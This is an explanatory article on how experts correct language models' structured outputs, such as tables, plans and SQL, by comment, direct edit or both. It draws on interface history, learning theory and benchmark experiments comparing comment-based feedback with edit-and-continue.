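# Correcting a language model's structured output: descriptive feedback, direct editing and both combined

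## The three forms of feedback and the errors they must correct

Besides prose, people ask language models for database queries, working programs, tables of figures drawn from many papers, and project plans laid out as graphs of subtasks. This output is structured, meaning that it has parts and relations between them, and a person can address each of these separately, whether it is a cell, an arrow or a line of code. The artefact is the particular output, such as a table or plan, that someone is correcting.

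Models make mistakes in such artefacts, and the person who notices them is often an expert in the subject but not in language models. That expert can respond in three ways. Descriptive feedback is a comment in natural language, which the model must interpret and carry out. Direct editing means changing the artefact by hand, by typing or through a graphical interface, so that the change takes effect without the model having to interpret it. Combined feedback uses both on the same artefact, together or in turn. People can also rate or rank a model's outputs, but *Bridging the Gap* (2023), a survey of human feedback for text generation, notes that scores and rankings cannot show in detail what is wrong. It treats natural-language comments and small corrections as two further formats.

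### From the expert's intention to the changed artefact

He, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System*, put the difference between a comment and an edit into two short formulas. They built a prototype in which a language model, the planner, draws up a plan for several specialised AI agents as a graph of subtasks, and a person revises it. Write P for the current plan and P′ for the revised one. For a direct edit,

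P′ = apply_ops(P, Δ)

where Δ is a set of edit operations, each one a defined change such as adding a node or replacing a value. Ordinary program code applies them, and the language model takes no part. For a comment,

P′ = planner(P, comment)

and here the planner is the language model itself. The expert first puts an intention into words, and the model then turns the words into a change. Either step can go wrong. An edit removes the second step but not the first, because the expert still has to express the intention in cells and arrows. Hutchins, Hollan and Norman (1985), in *Direct Manipulation Interfaces*, called this distance between a person's goals and what the system lets them specify the gulf of execution.

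A model can carry out a comment in several ways, which differ in how much of the correct output they put at risk. In full regeneration, the model rewrites the whole artefact, including the parts that were right. In a second method, the person selects a region S, the model rewrites only that region, and a program recombines it with the untouched remainder: P′ = planner(S, comment) ⊕ (P \ S), where ⊕ means fitting the pieces together. In a third, the model replies with a list of edit operations for a program to apply. The result can look exactly like a hand edit, but this method is still descriptive feedback because a model interprets the comment. Buttons can also blur the line between descriptive feedback and direct editing. For example, the prototype has a button that merges selected subtasks automatically, but the model works out what the merged subtask should be.

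Comments can be diagnostic, identifying what is wrong and leaving the repair to the model, or prescriptive, specifying what change to make. In a study by He and colleagues, 13 people at an industry research lab repaired faulty plans, and 169 of their 178 messages were prescriptive. Participants wrote diagnostic comments mainly when something had broken and they were looking for the cause. All of them used language models daily or constantly, and the tasks had definite answers, so other experts may well write a larger share of diagnostic comments.

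### Edits that end the matter and edits that the model continues

When an expert only edits the output by hand, the new value replaces the old one and nothing further happens. Translators call this arrangement traditional post-editing. *How to deal with errors in machine translation* (O'Brien, 2022) describes it as a process in which the machine translates an entire segment and the translator gets a static suggestion to correct or discard.

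Edit with continuation is something else. The person edits part of the output, removes what depended on it, and the model writes the rest anew. Machine translation had a version of this well before large language models. In the systems of Barrachina, Bender and colleagues (2009), in *Statistical Approaches to Computer-Assisted Translation*, the translator accepts the beginning of a suggested sentence and types the next word, or a few letters of it. That fixes a prefix t<sub>p</sub>. The system then searches for the most probable ending t<sub>s</sub>, given the source sentence s and the prefix:

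t̂<sub>s</sub> = argmax Pr(t<sub>s</sub> | s, t<sub>p</sub>)

The system keeps the prefix and can change anything after it. The cycle repeats until the translator is satisfied. *IMTLab* (2023), a platform for building and testing such systems, converts the user's edits into a template of words that the next translation should contain. A user can stop the exchange at any point and finish by ordinary post-editing, so one tool supports both kinds of editing.

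Choi, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *In-Place Feedback*, brought the idea to language models. The user corrects an error in the model's previous answer and deletes the later text that relied on it, and the model continues from there. In an ordinary chat, the model would write its next version from the question and all earlier answers and comments, so the faulty text would stay in its context. Choi and colleagues suspect that this accumulation of errors is a major reason models fail to carry out comments. The method needs an interface that lets a model continue a partly written answer, and they report that most commercial providers do not offer one.

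The model can't undo a plain edit, because it never touches the artefact again. With continuation, the model resumes work after the edit and can change it. In the logic puzzles that Choi and colleagues used, models often overwrote corrections when their reasoning returned to the same cell. A good result for "editing" may therefore owe as much to the model's continuation as to the expert's edit. Continuation also suits text better than tables or graphs, because what depends on a sentence in a written argument mostly comes after it, whereas the dependent cells in a table can be anywhere, and the expert has to know where they are before removing them.

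### Where the forms come from

The theory behind direct editing comes from research on computer interfaces. Shneiderman (1983), in *Direct Manipulation*, asked why some programs delighted their users when most were only grudgingly accepted. The programs users enjoyed kept the object of interest visible, offered quick, reversible actions in small steps, and let users act on the object itself instead of typing commands. Shneiderman compared this to driving a car, which nobody would want to steer by issuing a command to turn left 30 degrees and then another to check the position. Hutchins and colleagues (1985) explained the appeal by contrasting two metaphors for an interface: a conversation, in which the user describes a world to an intermediary, and a model world, in which the user acts on the objects directly. Commenting on a language model's output is a return to conversation, though with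 a far more capable intermediary than any that existed in 1985.

Hand correction of machine output is older still. Koponen (2016), in *Is machine translation post-editing worth the effort?*, traces it to a 1958 RAND Corporation plan for translating Russian scientific papers. A post-editor, who needed no Russian, was to correct the machine's English using a grammatical code for every word. The programme ended in the early 1960s, and in 1966 ALPAC, a US government committee, judged post-editing not worth the effort compared with human translation. The European Union and the Pan-American Health Organization nevertheless used it from the 1970s, and it later became common in the translation industry.

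Free-form comments on structured output have a shorter history. *Speak to your Parser* (Elgohary, Hosseini and Hassan Awadallah, 2020) is an important early study of such comments, applied to systems that turn questions into SQL, the standard language for querying databases. Most earlier work had treated this task as a single attempt. Elgohary and colleagues showed ten annotators, who knew no SQL, a question and a plain-language explanation of the query a system had produced for it, and asked them to write a correction of at most 15 tokens (roughly, words). One question asked for all locations with "film" in their names, and the query returned addresses. The annotator wrote, "Address is wrong. I want the name of the locations."

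In a sample of 200 such comments, 81.5% fully described the repair, 13.5% described part of it, and 5% only rephrased the question. Most of the incomplete comments were about queries that were badly wrong. The best model of the time corrected 25.1% of the queries, but that figure is now only of historical interest. The estimate for human correctors, coincidentally also 81.5%, is still useful. If people fail on nearly a fifth of the cases, some of the failures are probably due to the comments rather than to whoever reads them.

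The idea of combining the two forms also predates language models. *The Role Of Natural Language In A Multimodal Interface* (Cohen, 1992) describes Shoptalk, a decision-support system for manufacturing in which users could type sentences and act on graphics. They used language for objects not on the screen, relations in time and large sets. Direct manipulation helped establish what a word like "it" referred to, which language alone can leave ambiguous.

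### Four kinds of error in one table

Suppose a model extracts data from 12 clinical trial reports into a table with one row per trial and five columns: trial name, number of people enrolled, daily dose, length of follow-up, and share of participants who improved. An expert who needs the table for a review checks it and finds three faults.

A local error is one wrong value, such as the follow-up in row 7, which reads 62 weeks where the report has 26. A systematic error is one wrong rule repeated in many places. The dose column gives micrograms in every row, but the review needs milligrams. A structural error is a missing or misplaced part on which others depend. The table has no column for participants who dropped out, and all 12 shares depend on that number because the review counts improvement only among people who finished. If a trial enrolled 200 people, 20 dropped out, and 90 finished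 and improved, the table shows 45%, but the right figure is 90 of 180, or 50%.

A share of 94% in row 4, when no other trial exceeds 60%, would be an unclear error. The expert sees that something is probably wrong but cannot say what the figure should be.

| Error | Comment | Direct edit | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local | "Follow-up in row 7 should be 26 weeks." | Type 26 over 62 | Type 26, then ask the model to check the other 11 follow-up times |
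| Systematic | "Convert all doses from micrograms to milligrams." | Retype 12 doses and the heading | Convert row 1 by hand, then ask for the same in the other 11 rows |
| Structural | "Add a column for dropouts and recalculate the shares among those who finished." | Insert the column, look up 12 numbers, recalculate 12 shares | Insert and name the column, then ask the model to fill it and recalculate |
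| Unclear | "94% in row 4 looks too high. Check the report." | Nothing to type until the expert has found the right figure | Select the cell, ask for the passage behind it, then type the right figure |

The systematic error shows a long-known weakness of editing by hand. Hutchins and colleagues observed that a repetitive operation is better done through a symbolic description, and that direct manipulation makes it hard to distinguish a single element from a whole class. But the description must be unambiguous. "Doses should be in milligrams" could mean converting the numbers or only changing the heading, and if the model changes only the heading, every dose will be wrong by a factor of 1,000.

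How much correction the structural error needs depends largely on whether the artefact stores the relations between its values. Shneiderman held up VisiCalc, an early spreadsheet, as a prime example. If column 4 is defined as the sum of columns 1 to 3, changing any of them updates column 4 immediately. In a spreadsheet with the right formulas, the shares would update once the dropout numbers were entered. A table that a model has written as plain text contains no formulas, so adding a column leaves 12 shares out of date.

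A hand edit alone does not help with the unclear error. Hutchins and colleagues warned that direct manipulation is not meant to help with a poor understanding of the task. But the unclear error becomes a local one once the expert opens report 4 and finds the true figure.

How common each kind of error is will vary with the task and the model. In Elgohary and colleagues' data, more than 78% of the faulty database queries were within three edits of the correct query, and 68.1% of the edits affected a single token, usually a table or column name. Those look like local errors, but many of the edits involved joining two tables, so a short edit can still repair a structural error.

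### How to judge a correction

An expert who asks for a correction wants the model to make it, update the other parts that depend on it, and leave everything else alone. Uptake is the share of requested corrections that appear in the next version. Propagation is the updating of dependent parts. Collateral change is an unrequested change to a part that was already right.

Choi and colleagues measure all three on logic puzzles whose solution is a grid, comparing each version cell by cell with the next. For uptake, they use the proportion of cells named in the feedback that are now correct. For collateral change, they use the proportion of previously correct cells that are still correct. For propagation, they count the wrong cells that the model corrected even though the feedback did not name them.

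In the trial table, 35 of the 60 cells are right and 25 are wrong. The wrong cells are one follow-up time, 12 doses and 12 shares. Suppose the expert writes only "add a column for dropouts". The model adds the column with 12 correct numbers, so uptake is complete. It also recalculates 9 of the 12 shares correctly but spoils one correct follow-up time, so 34 of the 35 correct cells survive, about 97%. By the puzzle measure, the model has repaired 9 of the 25 wrong cells that the expert didn't name, or 36%. But only the shares depend on the new column, and the model fixed 75% of those. The measure works better in a puzzle, where the clues tie the cells together, than in a table with several unrelated faults.

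He and colleagues check for collateral change differently, using plan stability, the fraction of subtasks outside the target that remain unchanged. This suits their benchmark, where each plan contains one planted fault. In the trial table, the nine repaired shares would count as disturbance if the target were only the new column.

Correcting output also takes effort from the expert. O'Brien credits the translation researcher Hans-Peter Krings with separating three dimensions of effort: temporal (how long the work takes), technical (the keystrokes and mouse actions) and cognitive (the reading, comparing and deciding). Researchers often estimate technical effort by edit distance, the smallest number of operations that turns one text into another. Turning 62 into 26, for example, takes two operations. Edit distance doesn't measure the time spent finding the right page of the report, and Koponen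 likewise cautions that the number of changes may not reflect the effort involved. Cognitive effort is the hardest to observe, so researchers replay screen recordings, track eye movements or ask people to think aloud.

Edit distance is an even worse measure of the effort a comment takes. Annotators in Elgohary and colleagues' study spent six minutes on average on each annotation, which was limited to 15 tokens, so typing can only have been a small part of the work. They also never had to check the result. An expert who comments on a real artefact must wait for the new version and then check it. If the model regenerates the whole artefact, the expert must check all of it, since any cell may have changed.

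## What theory predicts about comments and edits

Checking a new version takes the expert time, so a comment is worthwhile only if it gives the model enough information. When the expert changes 62 to 26 in row 7 of the trial table, the model gets at most one exact value and no reason for the change. The extraction may have swapped two digits, or it may have taken the figure from the wrong report, in which case other cells in the row are suspect too. The comment "Convert all doses from micrograms to milligrams" covers 12 cells, and would cover 1,200 in a longer table, but the model has to interpret it.

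### Examples and rules

In *Show or tell?*, Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2023) studied a similar contrast in how people teach each other. They paired up players of an online game in which the learner moved a figure to collect coloured shapes that each added or subtracted a point. The teacher, who could see the values, either sent chat messages or replayed the level while the learner watched. Among the 208 pairs who finished, messages conveyed complex rules better than demonstrations did. Learners who had only watched tended to infer a simpler rule than the true one.

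A second experiment, with 284 pairs, hid the shapes and colours from some of the teachers but still showed them which objects were valuable. Messages from these teachers worked much worse, while demonstrations worked almost as well. In an earlier version of the game, reported in *Show or Tell?* (Sumers, Ho and Griffiths, 2020), pairs using chat averaged 100 points when the teacher saw the same display as the learner and 59 when the teacher did not, the same average as people who played without a teacher. Pairs using demonstrations averaged 98 and 105 respectively. *Characterizing tradeoffs between teaching via language and demonstrations in multi-agent systems* (2023) reports a related pattern in simulated agents, that demonstration did better on easy tasks and language on hard ones.

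An edit can be ambiguous in the same way as a demonstration, although it also marks a particular value as wrong. A learner who sees the teacher pick up a pink circle cannot tell whether it is valuable because it is pink, round or both. Similarly, a model that sees the first dose change from 500 to 0.5 cannot tell whether all 12 doses need converting or whether this one was too high by a factor of 1,000. A comment can resolve the ambiguity if the expert and the model share names for the things they need to refer to. Column headings and row numbers help, but pointing may work better in a diagram of unlabelled boxes.

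The value of a general rule grows with the number of cases it covers. Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), in *How to talk so AI will learn*, worked this out for a speaker who advises a mushroom picker. The speaker can name one mushroom to pick, which is an instruction, or give the value of one feature, such as a colour. The picker then makes H choices, the first from a patch that the speaker can see and the rest from patches that nobody has seen yet. The average value of an utterance u is

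U(u) = (1/H) · U<sub>present</sub>(u) + (1 − 1/H) · U<sub>future</sub>(u)

If H is 1, only the visible patch counts, and instructions did best in the simulations. As H grows, the unseen patches count for more, and statements about features overtake instructions. For a table, H is roughly the number of cells a correction applies to. Both kinds of advice were in words, so the relevant difference is how general the content is. The comment "follow-up in row 7 should be 26 weeks" therefore carries no more information than the edit does.

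### Feedback as a choice from a set of options

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, proposed a way to describe very different kinds of feedback with one formula. They had robots in mind that must infer what a person wants. On their account, a person who gives feedback picks an option c* from a set of options C, and tends to pick one that leads to a good result. A reward function r, unknown to the robot, gives each possible behaviour a number for how good the person thinks it is. A sentence or a push is not itself a behaviour, so a grounding function ψ translates each option into the behaviour it calls for. The probability of a choice is then

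P(c* | r) = exp(β · r(ψ(c*))) / Σ<sub>c ∈ C</sub> exp(β · r(ψ(c)))

The number β measures how reliably the person picks the best option. At β = 0 the choice is random, and at very high values the person almost always picks the best one. The learner applies Bayes' rule to the formula, raising the probability of reward functions that make the observed choice likely.

The same approach applies to artefacts if possible versions of the table take the place of the robot's behaviours. Grounding an edit is then easy, because the edited table is one of those versions. It is harder to know which other versions were in the set C. If C contains only the old table and the new one, the model can conclude only that the new one is better. If C contains every change the expert could have made, the model can also conclude that the untouched cells were right, which is a bad inference if the expert never read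 them. The grounding also does not extend the change to other rows. When a person pushes a robot arm, Jeon and colleagues let the push smoothly bend the neighbouring parts of the movement. A table has no such smoothness, so a new dose in row 1 does not determine the dose in row 2.

With a comment, C is the set of comments the expert might have written, and the grounding maps each one to all the tables that fit its words. Taken literally, a comment can fit absurd tables. A model can satisfy "doses should be in milligrams" by deleting every dose, just as a robot can obey "Do not go into the water" by standing still. The choice formula makes such readings unlikely, because a person who wanted the doses deleted would have asked for that.

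The account also shows why combining the two forms can help. Jeon and colleagues multiply the probabilities of several pieces of feedback, assuming they are independent given the reward function. Suppose the expert changes the first dose from 500 to 0.5 and adds, "Doses should be in milligrams." The edit alone could mean that only the first dose was wrong, and the comment alone could mean that only the heading should change. Of the possible readings considered here, only converting all 12 doses fits both.

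The choice between editing and commenting, which Jeon and colleagues call the meta-choice, is itself informative. An expert who retypes one dose, when a comment about all of them would have been just as easy, probably does not want the others changed. But this inference depends on the model knowing which options the expert had. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) found that when a robot assumes the wrong set of options, some mismatches do considerable harm while others do none on average. For example, an expert may retype 12 doses because the tool has no comment box. A model that assumes there was one could mistake the edits for 12 unrelated corrections.

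### Learning from answers that are only slightly better

Experts who correct a faulty artefact rarely make it perfect. In *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning*, Shivaswamy and Joachims (2012) asked whether a system can still learn when the user returns a version that is only somewhat better. In round t, the system receives a context x<sub>t</sub>, such as a search query, and presents an object y<sub>t</sub>, such as a ranking. The user returns an improved object ȳ<sub>t</sub>. A utility function U measures how good each object is for the user, but the system never observes its values.

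The analysis needs two assumptions. One is that each correction closes at least a fraction α of the gap between the presented object and the best possible one, y*<sub>t</sub>, apart from a shortfall ξ<sub>t</sub> for corrections that miss this mark:

U(ȳ<sub>t</sub>) − U(y<sub>t</sub>) ≥ α · (U(y*<sub>t</sub>) − U(y<sub>t</sub>)) − ξ<sub>t</sub>

The other is that utility is linear: it is a weighted sum of features of the context and object, with a fixed but unknown list of weights w*. The learning rule is simple. The system presents whatever its current weights rate highest, then adds to them the features of the user's version minus the features of its own. Its average regret, the mean gap between the best object and the one it presented, obeys

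REG<sub>T</sub> ≤ (1/(αT)) · Σ ξ<sub>t</sub> + 2R‖w*‖ / (α√T)

where R is the largest possible length of a feature list. If every correction meets the standard, the first term vanishes and the bound shrinks with the square root of the number of rounds. It takes four times as many corrections to halve it. If users close only half as much of the gap, the bound doubles.

In the proof, the length of the weight vector is at most 2R√T because the system always presents the output it scores highest. Each correction increases the vector's inner product with w* by exactly the utility that the user added, so the users' total improvement cannot exceed 2R√T · ‖w*‖. Since each improvement covers at least a fraction α of the gap, the total gap is at most 1/α times the total improvement. Shivaswamy and Joachims also proved that no algorithm can beat the 1/√T rate in general.

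They checked the central assumption on search records from 16 students, treating clicked results as if the student had moved them to the top. The rearranged list was better than the original for about 60% of queries and worse for about 10%. Goetschalckx, Fern and Tadepalli (2014), in *Coactive Learning for Locally Optimal Problem Solving*, extended the theory to experts who can make only small local improvements and bounded the average effort these experts spend.

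The assumption that every edited version is an improvement can fail for tables. If an expert converts one dose out of 12 and leaves the rest, the table has mixed units, which is arguably worse than using the wrong unit throughout. In the formula, this correction adds to ξ. A hand edit that fixes only part of a systematic or structural error can therefore mislead a learner that relies on the assumption.

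It also matters which error the expert chooses to fix. Dasgupta and Luby (2017), in *Learning from partial correction*, studied an expert who sees c parts of a structure at a time and corrects just one. They proved that a learner reaches an error rate of at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, within a number of rounds of order (c/ε) · log(|H|/δ), where |H| is the number of candidate structures. This bound holds whichever errors the expert picks, but the choice can speed learning up or slow it down by a factor of up to c. In one of their examples, the learner must find a cut-off point on a line, and the expert always fixes the most glaring mistake, which is the one furthest from the true cut-off. This correction is the least informative because it excludes the fewest cut-offs. Experts who fix the worst error first may therefore be making a sensible choice for improving the output but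 slowing the learner down.

### When comments teach faster than scores

Coactive learning does not model comments, but *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (Xu, Nie and colleagues, 2025) presents a theory that does. In this theory, an agent acts, receives feedback in words and never sees its score. It considers a set of hypotheses, each a text that fully describes the problem, and tries to eliminate the false ones.

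The guarantee depends on three main assumptions. First, the agent can work out from any hypothesis how good each action would be. Second, it can check whether a hypothesis is consistent with a comment, and it penalizes the hypothesis if not. Third, the comments are unbiased, meaning that the true hypothesis incurs the lowest penalty on average. This allows for an occasional careless comment, but not for a commenter who is systematically misleading.

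How hard the problem is depends on what Xu and colleagues call the transfer eluder dimension. Roughly, this is the length of the longest series of actions in which the comments on the earlier ones still leave the value of the next one open. They calculate it for an agent that must find a hidden solution of L steps, with m possibilities for each step:

| Feedback after a wrong attempt | Order of the dimension | For m = 10 and L = 5, ignoring constants |
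|---|---|---|
| Only that something is wrong | m<sup>L</sup> | 100,000 |
| Which step is the first wrong one | m · L | 50 |
| The correct version of that step | L | 5 |
| All the correct steps | 1 | 1 |

An agent given only a score has to search over whole solutions. If the feedback shows where the first mistake is, the agent can work out the solution one step at a time, but it still has to guess how to fix each mistake unless the feedback includes the correction.

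In the terms used for expert feedback, the second row of the table is a diagnostic comment and the third is a prescriptive one. But a direct edit to the first wrong step would contain the same information as the prescriptive comment. This theory therefore predicts that comments will be better than scores but no better than edits with the same content. Any advantage over edits has to come from comments that state a rule that applies in many places.

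Xu and colleagues also built an algorithm, HELiX, that keeps every hypothesis still roughly consistent with the comments and acts on the most promising. Over T rounds its total regret is at most of order

T<sup>3/4</sup> · (log N)<sup>1/4</sup> · √d

ignoring logarithmic factors, where N counts the hypotheses that differ noticeably from one another and d is the transfer eluder dimension. With N and d fixed, the average regret per round falls as T<sup>−1/4</sup>, so halving the bound takes 16 times as many rounds. That is slower than in coactive learning because the theory assumes so little about how the agent checks comments; with a more specific assumption, Xu and colleagues recover the faster rate. They also prove that d is no larger for comments than for scores if the comments let the agent tell apart any hypotheses that imply different scores. *Constraint Tree Exploration for Learning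 from Language Feedback* (2026) takes a related approach, in which each comment is evidence that the answer violated some hidden requirement.

The theory depends heavily on the assumption that the agent can interpret comments. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that language models may not propose good hypotheses or judge actions fairly. They tested HELiX with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, on the games Battleship and Minesweeper. It did better than ordinary prompting, but they did not compare comments with edits.

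A third theory comes closer to combined feedback. *Discriminative Feature Feedback with General Teacher Classes* (Bar Oz, Lechner and Sabato, 2025) considers a learner that classifies items and justifies each answer by pointing to an earlier item. When the learner is wrong, the teacher gives the correct label and names a feature that distinguishes the two items, as in "this is a horse, because it has no stripes". In one example, each item has infinitely many yes-or-no features, and a single unknown feature decides the label. An adversary can make the learner err in every round if the teacher gives only labels, but a learner that is also given the distinguishing feature errs at most once, because the first correction names the feature that decides the label.

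Bad reasons, however, can lead to many more mistakes. Suppose a learner would make at most d mistakes with a perfect teacher. If the teacher is wrong in up to k rounds, Bar Oz and colleagues show that the learner can limit its mistakes to (k + 1)d + k, and that in general it cannot do much better. For d = 5, three bad rounds raise the limit from 5 to 23. When the learner gets only labels, on a problem of the same difficulty, the limit grows much more slowly with k.

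Coactive learning and the theory of Xu and colleagues both follow a learner over many rounds and measure how far its answers fall short. Neither addresses the repair of a single artefact for immediate use, separates collateral change from other errors, or covers whether a correction reaches the cells that depend on it. The two main bounds also leave out the expert's time. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) does count larger user edits as worse, but it is about how to train a model on those edits.

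### The trial table in seconds

A rough calculation can fill part of this gap. For illustration only, it uses invented times of 10 seconds to edit a cell, 40 seconds to write a comment, and 3 seconds to re-read a cell after the model regenerates the table.

Suppose the trial table is a spreadsheet, and someone has already added an empty column for dropouts and formulas that will calculate the 12 shares from it. The table now has 72 cells. Of these, 25 need new content: one follow-up time, 12 doses and 12 dropout numbers. The other 47, including the share formulas, are correct.

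Editing everything by hand takes 25 × 10 = 250 seconds. An expert who only comments writes three comments, sends them together and re-reads the whole table, which takes 3 × 40 + 72 × 3 = 336 seconds. An expert who combines the two methods types the follow-up time, comments on the doses and the dropouts, and re-reads the whole table, which takes 10 + 80 + 216 = 306 seconds. The table below also gives the times for 120 rows, still with only one wrong follow-up time, and for an interface that highlights changes so that the expert re-reads only the changed cells.

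| Method | 12 rows | 120 rows |
|---|---|---|
| Direct editing | 250 s | 2,410 s |
| Comments, re-reading every cell | 336 s | 2,280 s |
| Combination, re-reading every cell | 306 s | 2,250 s |
| Comments, re-reading changed cells | 195 s | 843 s |
| Combination, re-reading changed cells | 162 s | 810 s |

If the expert has to re-read every cell, the three methods never differ by much in the longer table. The combination takes as long as editing at 40 rows, and comments alone take as long at 55. Highlighting the changes makes a far bigger difference, and the combination is then the fastest method from six rows upwards. So if a study finds comments slow, the cause may be a poor display of changes.

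The result also depends on the table's formulas. In a plain-text table, the expert would also have to retype the 12 shares, so editing by hand would take 370 seconds instead of 250. With full re-reading, it would then be the slowest of the three methods instead of the fastest.

An expert in a hurry might skip the re-reading. Suppose that full regeneration has a 1% chance of spoiling each of the 47 correct cells, independently of the others. The chance of at least one collateral change is then

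1 − 0.99<sup>47</sup> ≈ 0.38

or 38%. With 120 rows there are 479 correct cells, and some damage is almost certain (over 99%), with about five spoiled cells on average. Hand edits avoid this risk, as do edit operations confined to the cells in question. How often real models spoil correct cells is a matter for experiments.

The calculation leaves out failed comments. If each comment had an 80% chance of success, both comments in the combination would succeed 64% of the time. In the other 36% of cases, the expert would need at least one more comment and, without highlighting, another full reading, which would add at least 256 seconds.

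It also leaves out the time to look up missing values. Typing a dropout number takes 10 seconds only if the expert already has it. If finding each one takes a minute, directly editing the 12-row table takes 12 minutes longer, far more than all the differences above. A model with access to the reports could find the numbers itself, but three seconds is only enough to glance at a number, and an expert who wants to verify it must still open the report.

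### Predictions for each kind of error

For a local error, direct editing should be faster and more accurate than commenting. The edit already contains everything the model would need, so involving the model can only add delay and risk. An experiment in which people fixed single wrong values faster by commenting than by typing would count against this prediction, unless they had trouble finding or reaching the cell.

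Commenting should be more efficient than direct editing for a systematic error, but only if the error affects enough cells. With the invented figures, a comment is more efficient than retyping from six affected cells upwards if the interface highlights changes. If the expert must re-read all 72 cells, the threshold rises to 26. The 12 affected doses fall between these thresholds, so either method could be more efficient, depending on the interface. Adding one edited example should help most when the comment's wording is ambiguous.

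Hand edits should work well for structural errors when formulas or links automatically apply the change to the other parts it affects. In plain text, an expert should do better by setting up the new part and letting the model fill it in than by doing everything by hand.

Comments should work better than direct edits for unclear errors, almost by default. But these comments will mostly be diagnostic, and Xu and colleagues' calculation suggests that diagnostic comments should take more rounds than prescriptive ones.

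The theories also imply that an expert's mistake can spread further through a comment than through a direct edit. A wrong value typed into one dose cell affects that dose and whatever is calculated from it, while a wrong conversion rule in a comment affects all 12 doses. A model that carries out comments faithfully will spread the error more reliably than one that does not.

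## Simulated experts: does the model carry out the correction?

Researchers can measure how faithfully models carry out corrections without recruiting experts. A second model, given the right answer, stands in for the expert and corrects thousands of answers under identical conditions. Choi and colleagues compared comments and edit-with-continuation this way.

### One correction, two ways to deliver it

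Both procedures begin with the model under test answering a question. If the answer is wrong, a feedback agent, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, compares it with the correct one, finds the earliest serious error, explains it in two or three sentences and advises the model how to fix it. The agent must not reveal the final answer, and a program masks the answer if the agent reveals it anyway.

With ordinary comments, this feedback reaches the model M as a new message. If x is the question and f stands for a comment, the next answer y<sub>t</sub> is

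y<sub>t</sub> = M(x, y<sub>0</sub>, f<sub>0</sub>, …, y<sub>t−1</sub>, f<sub>t−1</sub>)

With edit with continuation, an editing agent (GPT-5-mini again) applies the feedback to the answer itself. It picks the shortest passage that has to change and writes a replacement. A program inserts the replacement and deletes everything after it. If ỹ stands for the text that remains, the next answer is

y<sub>t</sub> = ỹ<sub>t−1</sub> + M(x, ỹ<sub>t−1</sub>)

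where + joins the old beginning to the new ending. The model no longer sees the error, the deleted text or any of its earlier answers.

One question was about $10,000 in a savings certificate at 4% a year, with interest added every six months. After six months the owner moves the money to a similar certificate at 5%, and the model had to calculate the balance six months later. It wrongly counted 6/2 = 3 interest periods in the first half-year. The editing agent changed this to one period, the program deleted the rest of the output, and the model continued from there. It got $10,200 for the first half-year and then $10,455, which is correct.

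Both procedures start from the same diagnosis, but the edit gives the model more help because the editing agent has already changed the faulty passage as advised. After a comment, the model has to make the change itself.

### Results for five models

Choi and colleagues used five benchmarks. MATH-hard has 500 difficult mathematics problems. MMLU-pro has 493 questions from many subjects, and GPQA has 126 graduate-level science questions. They used both without the usual multiple-choice options. LiveCodeBench has programming problems, and the researchers checked the programs by running them on test cases. ZebraLogic has 573 logic puzzles whose solution is a grid.

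The five models, all with downloadable weights, are Gemma 3 (4 and 27 billion parameters), Qwen2.5 (7 billion) and Llama 3.1 (8 and 70 billion). The three small models received nine rounds of feedback after their first answer, and the two larger ones received four. Except in the puzzles, accuracy is cumulative, so a question counts as solved if any of the model's answers to it is correct.

The table gives the percentage solved after four rounds, first for comments and then for edit with continuation. For ZebraLogic, the feedback in each round listed up to four wrong cells.

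| Model | MATH-hard | MMLU-pro | GPQA | ZebraLogic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4B | 76.0 / 77.8 | 68.4 / 73.6 | 15.1 / 38.9 | 27.1 / 44.1 |
| Qwen 7B | 79.2 / 85.2 | 77.3 / 81.9 | 40.5 / 51.6 | 24.9 / 53.4 |
| Llama 8B | 59.8 / 66.8 | 69.0 / 76.5 | 27.0 / 43.7 | 22.5 / 35.9 |
| Gemma 27B | 91.0 / 92.4 | 80.5 / 83.4 | 51.6 / 58.7 | 48.2 / 65.3 |
| Llama 70B | 74.6 / 76.8 | 77.9 / 81.3 | 50.8 / 53.2 | 69.1 / 74.0 |

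Editing scores higher than comments for every combination of model and task, but the margin depends heavily on the model. On GPQA, the small models gained 11 to 24 percentage points from editing, Gemma 27B gained 7, and Llama 70B gained 2.4 (three questions). On LiveCodeBench, the two larger models gained 3.0 and 1.2 points. However, when the puzzle feedback named only two wrong cells instead of four, Llama 70B did slightly better with comments (49.2% against 47.5%).

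Choi and colleagues attribute the narrower gap mainly to the larger models' high scores, which leave less room to improve. That can't fully explain the GPQA results, where both larger models still failed about half the questions after four rounds of comments. Their other explanation, that makers have trained these models more thoroughly to follow instructions, fits better. It implies that the advantage of editing could shrink further with stronger models, although Gemma 27B's 17 points on ZebraLogic are a reason not to extrapolate too confidently.

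In the tests of the small models, editing also used 79.1% fewer tokens than commenting, because the model neither re-read the whole conversation nor rewrote the parts that were right. The experiment did not measure the expert's effort, since no human expert took part.

### How much of the gain comes from continuing?

Edit with continuation gives the model a repaired passage, and it also makes that passage the beginning of the next answer. Choi and colleagues separated the two in an ablation, a test that removes one ingredient of a method to see how much it contributes. They sent the edited text to the model as an ordinary message and let the model write a new answer. For Qwen on GPQA, cumulative accuracy after nine rounds was as follows:

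| What the model received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Comments | 0.460 |
| Edited text, sent as a message | 0.611 |
| Edited text, to continue from | 0.691 |

Giving the model the repaired passage instead of advice about it accounts for 15 of the 23 points between the first row and the last, and continuing accounts for the other 8. So about two thirds of the gain required no special interface, at least for this model and these 126 questions.

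The editing agent's skill may therefore explain much of the result. On the 30 problems of AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, Qwen solved one problem unaided, three after nine rounds of comments, and 14 after nine rounds of edits. A small model can fail to act on advice about a step that is too hard for it, whereas an edit supplies the step. A human expert would have to write that step to get the same effect.

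Choi and colleagues also tried shortening the conversation while still giving feedback as comments. In one variant, tested on ZebraLogic, the model saw only the question, its latest answer and the latest comment. It still did worse than with edits. In another, it saw its latest answer and at most the three most recent comments. Qwen's final accuracy on GPQA was 38.9%, lower than with the full conversation. These results make it less likely that errors accumulating over many turns are the main obstacle, because a single faulty answer in the context was enough to cause problems.

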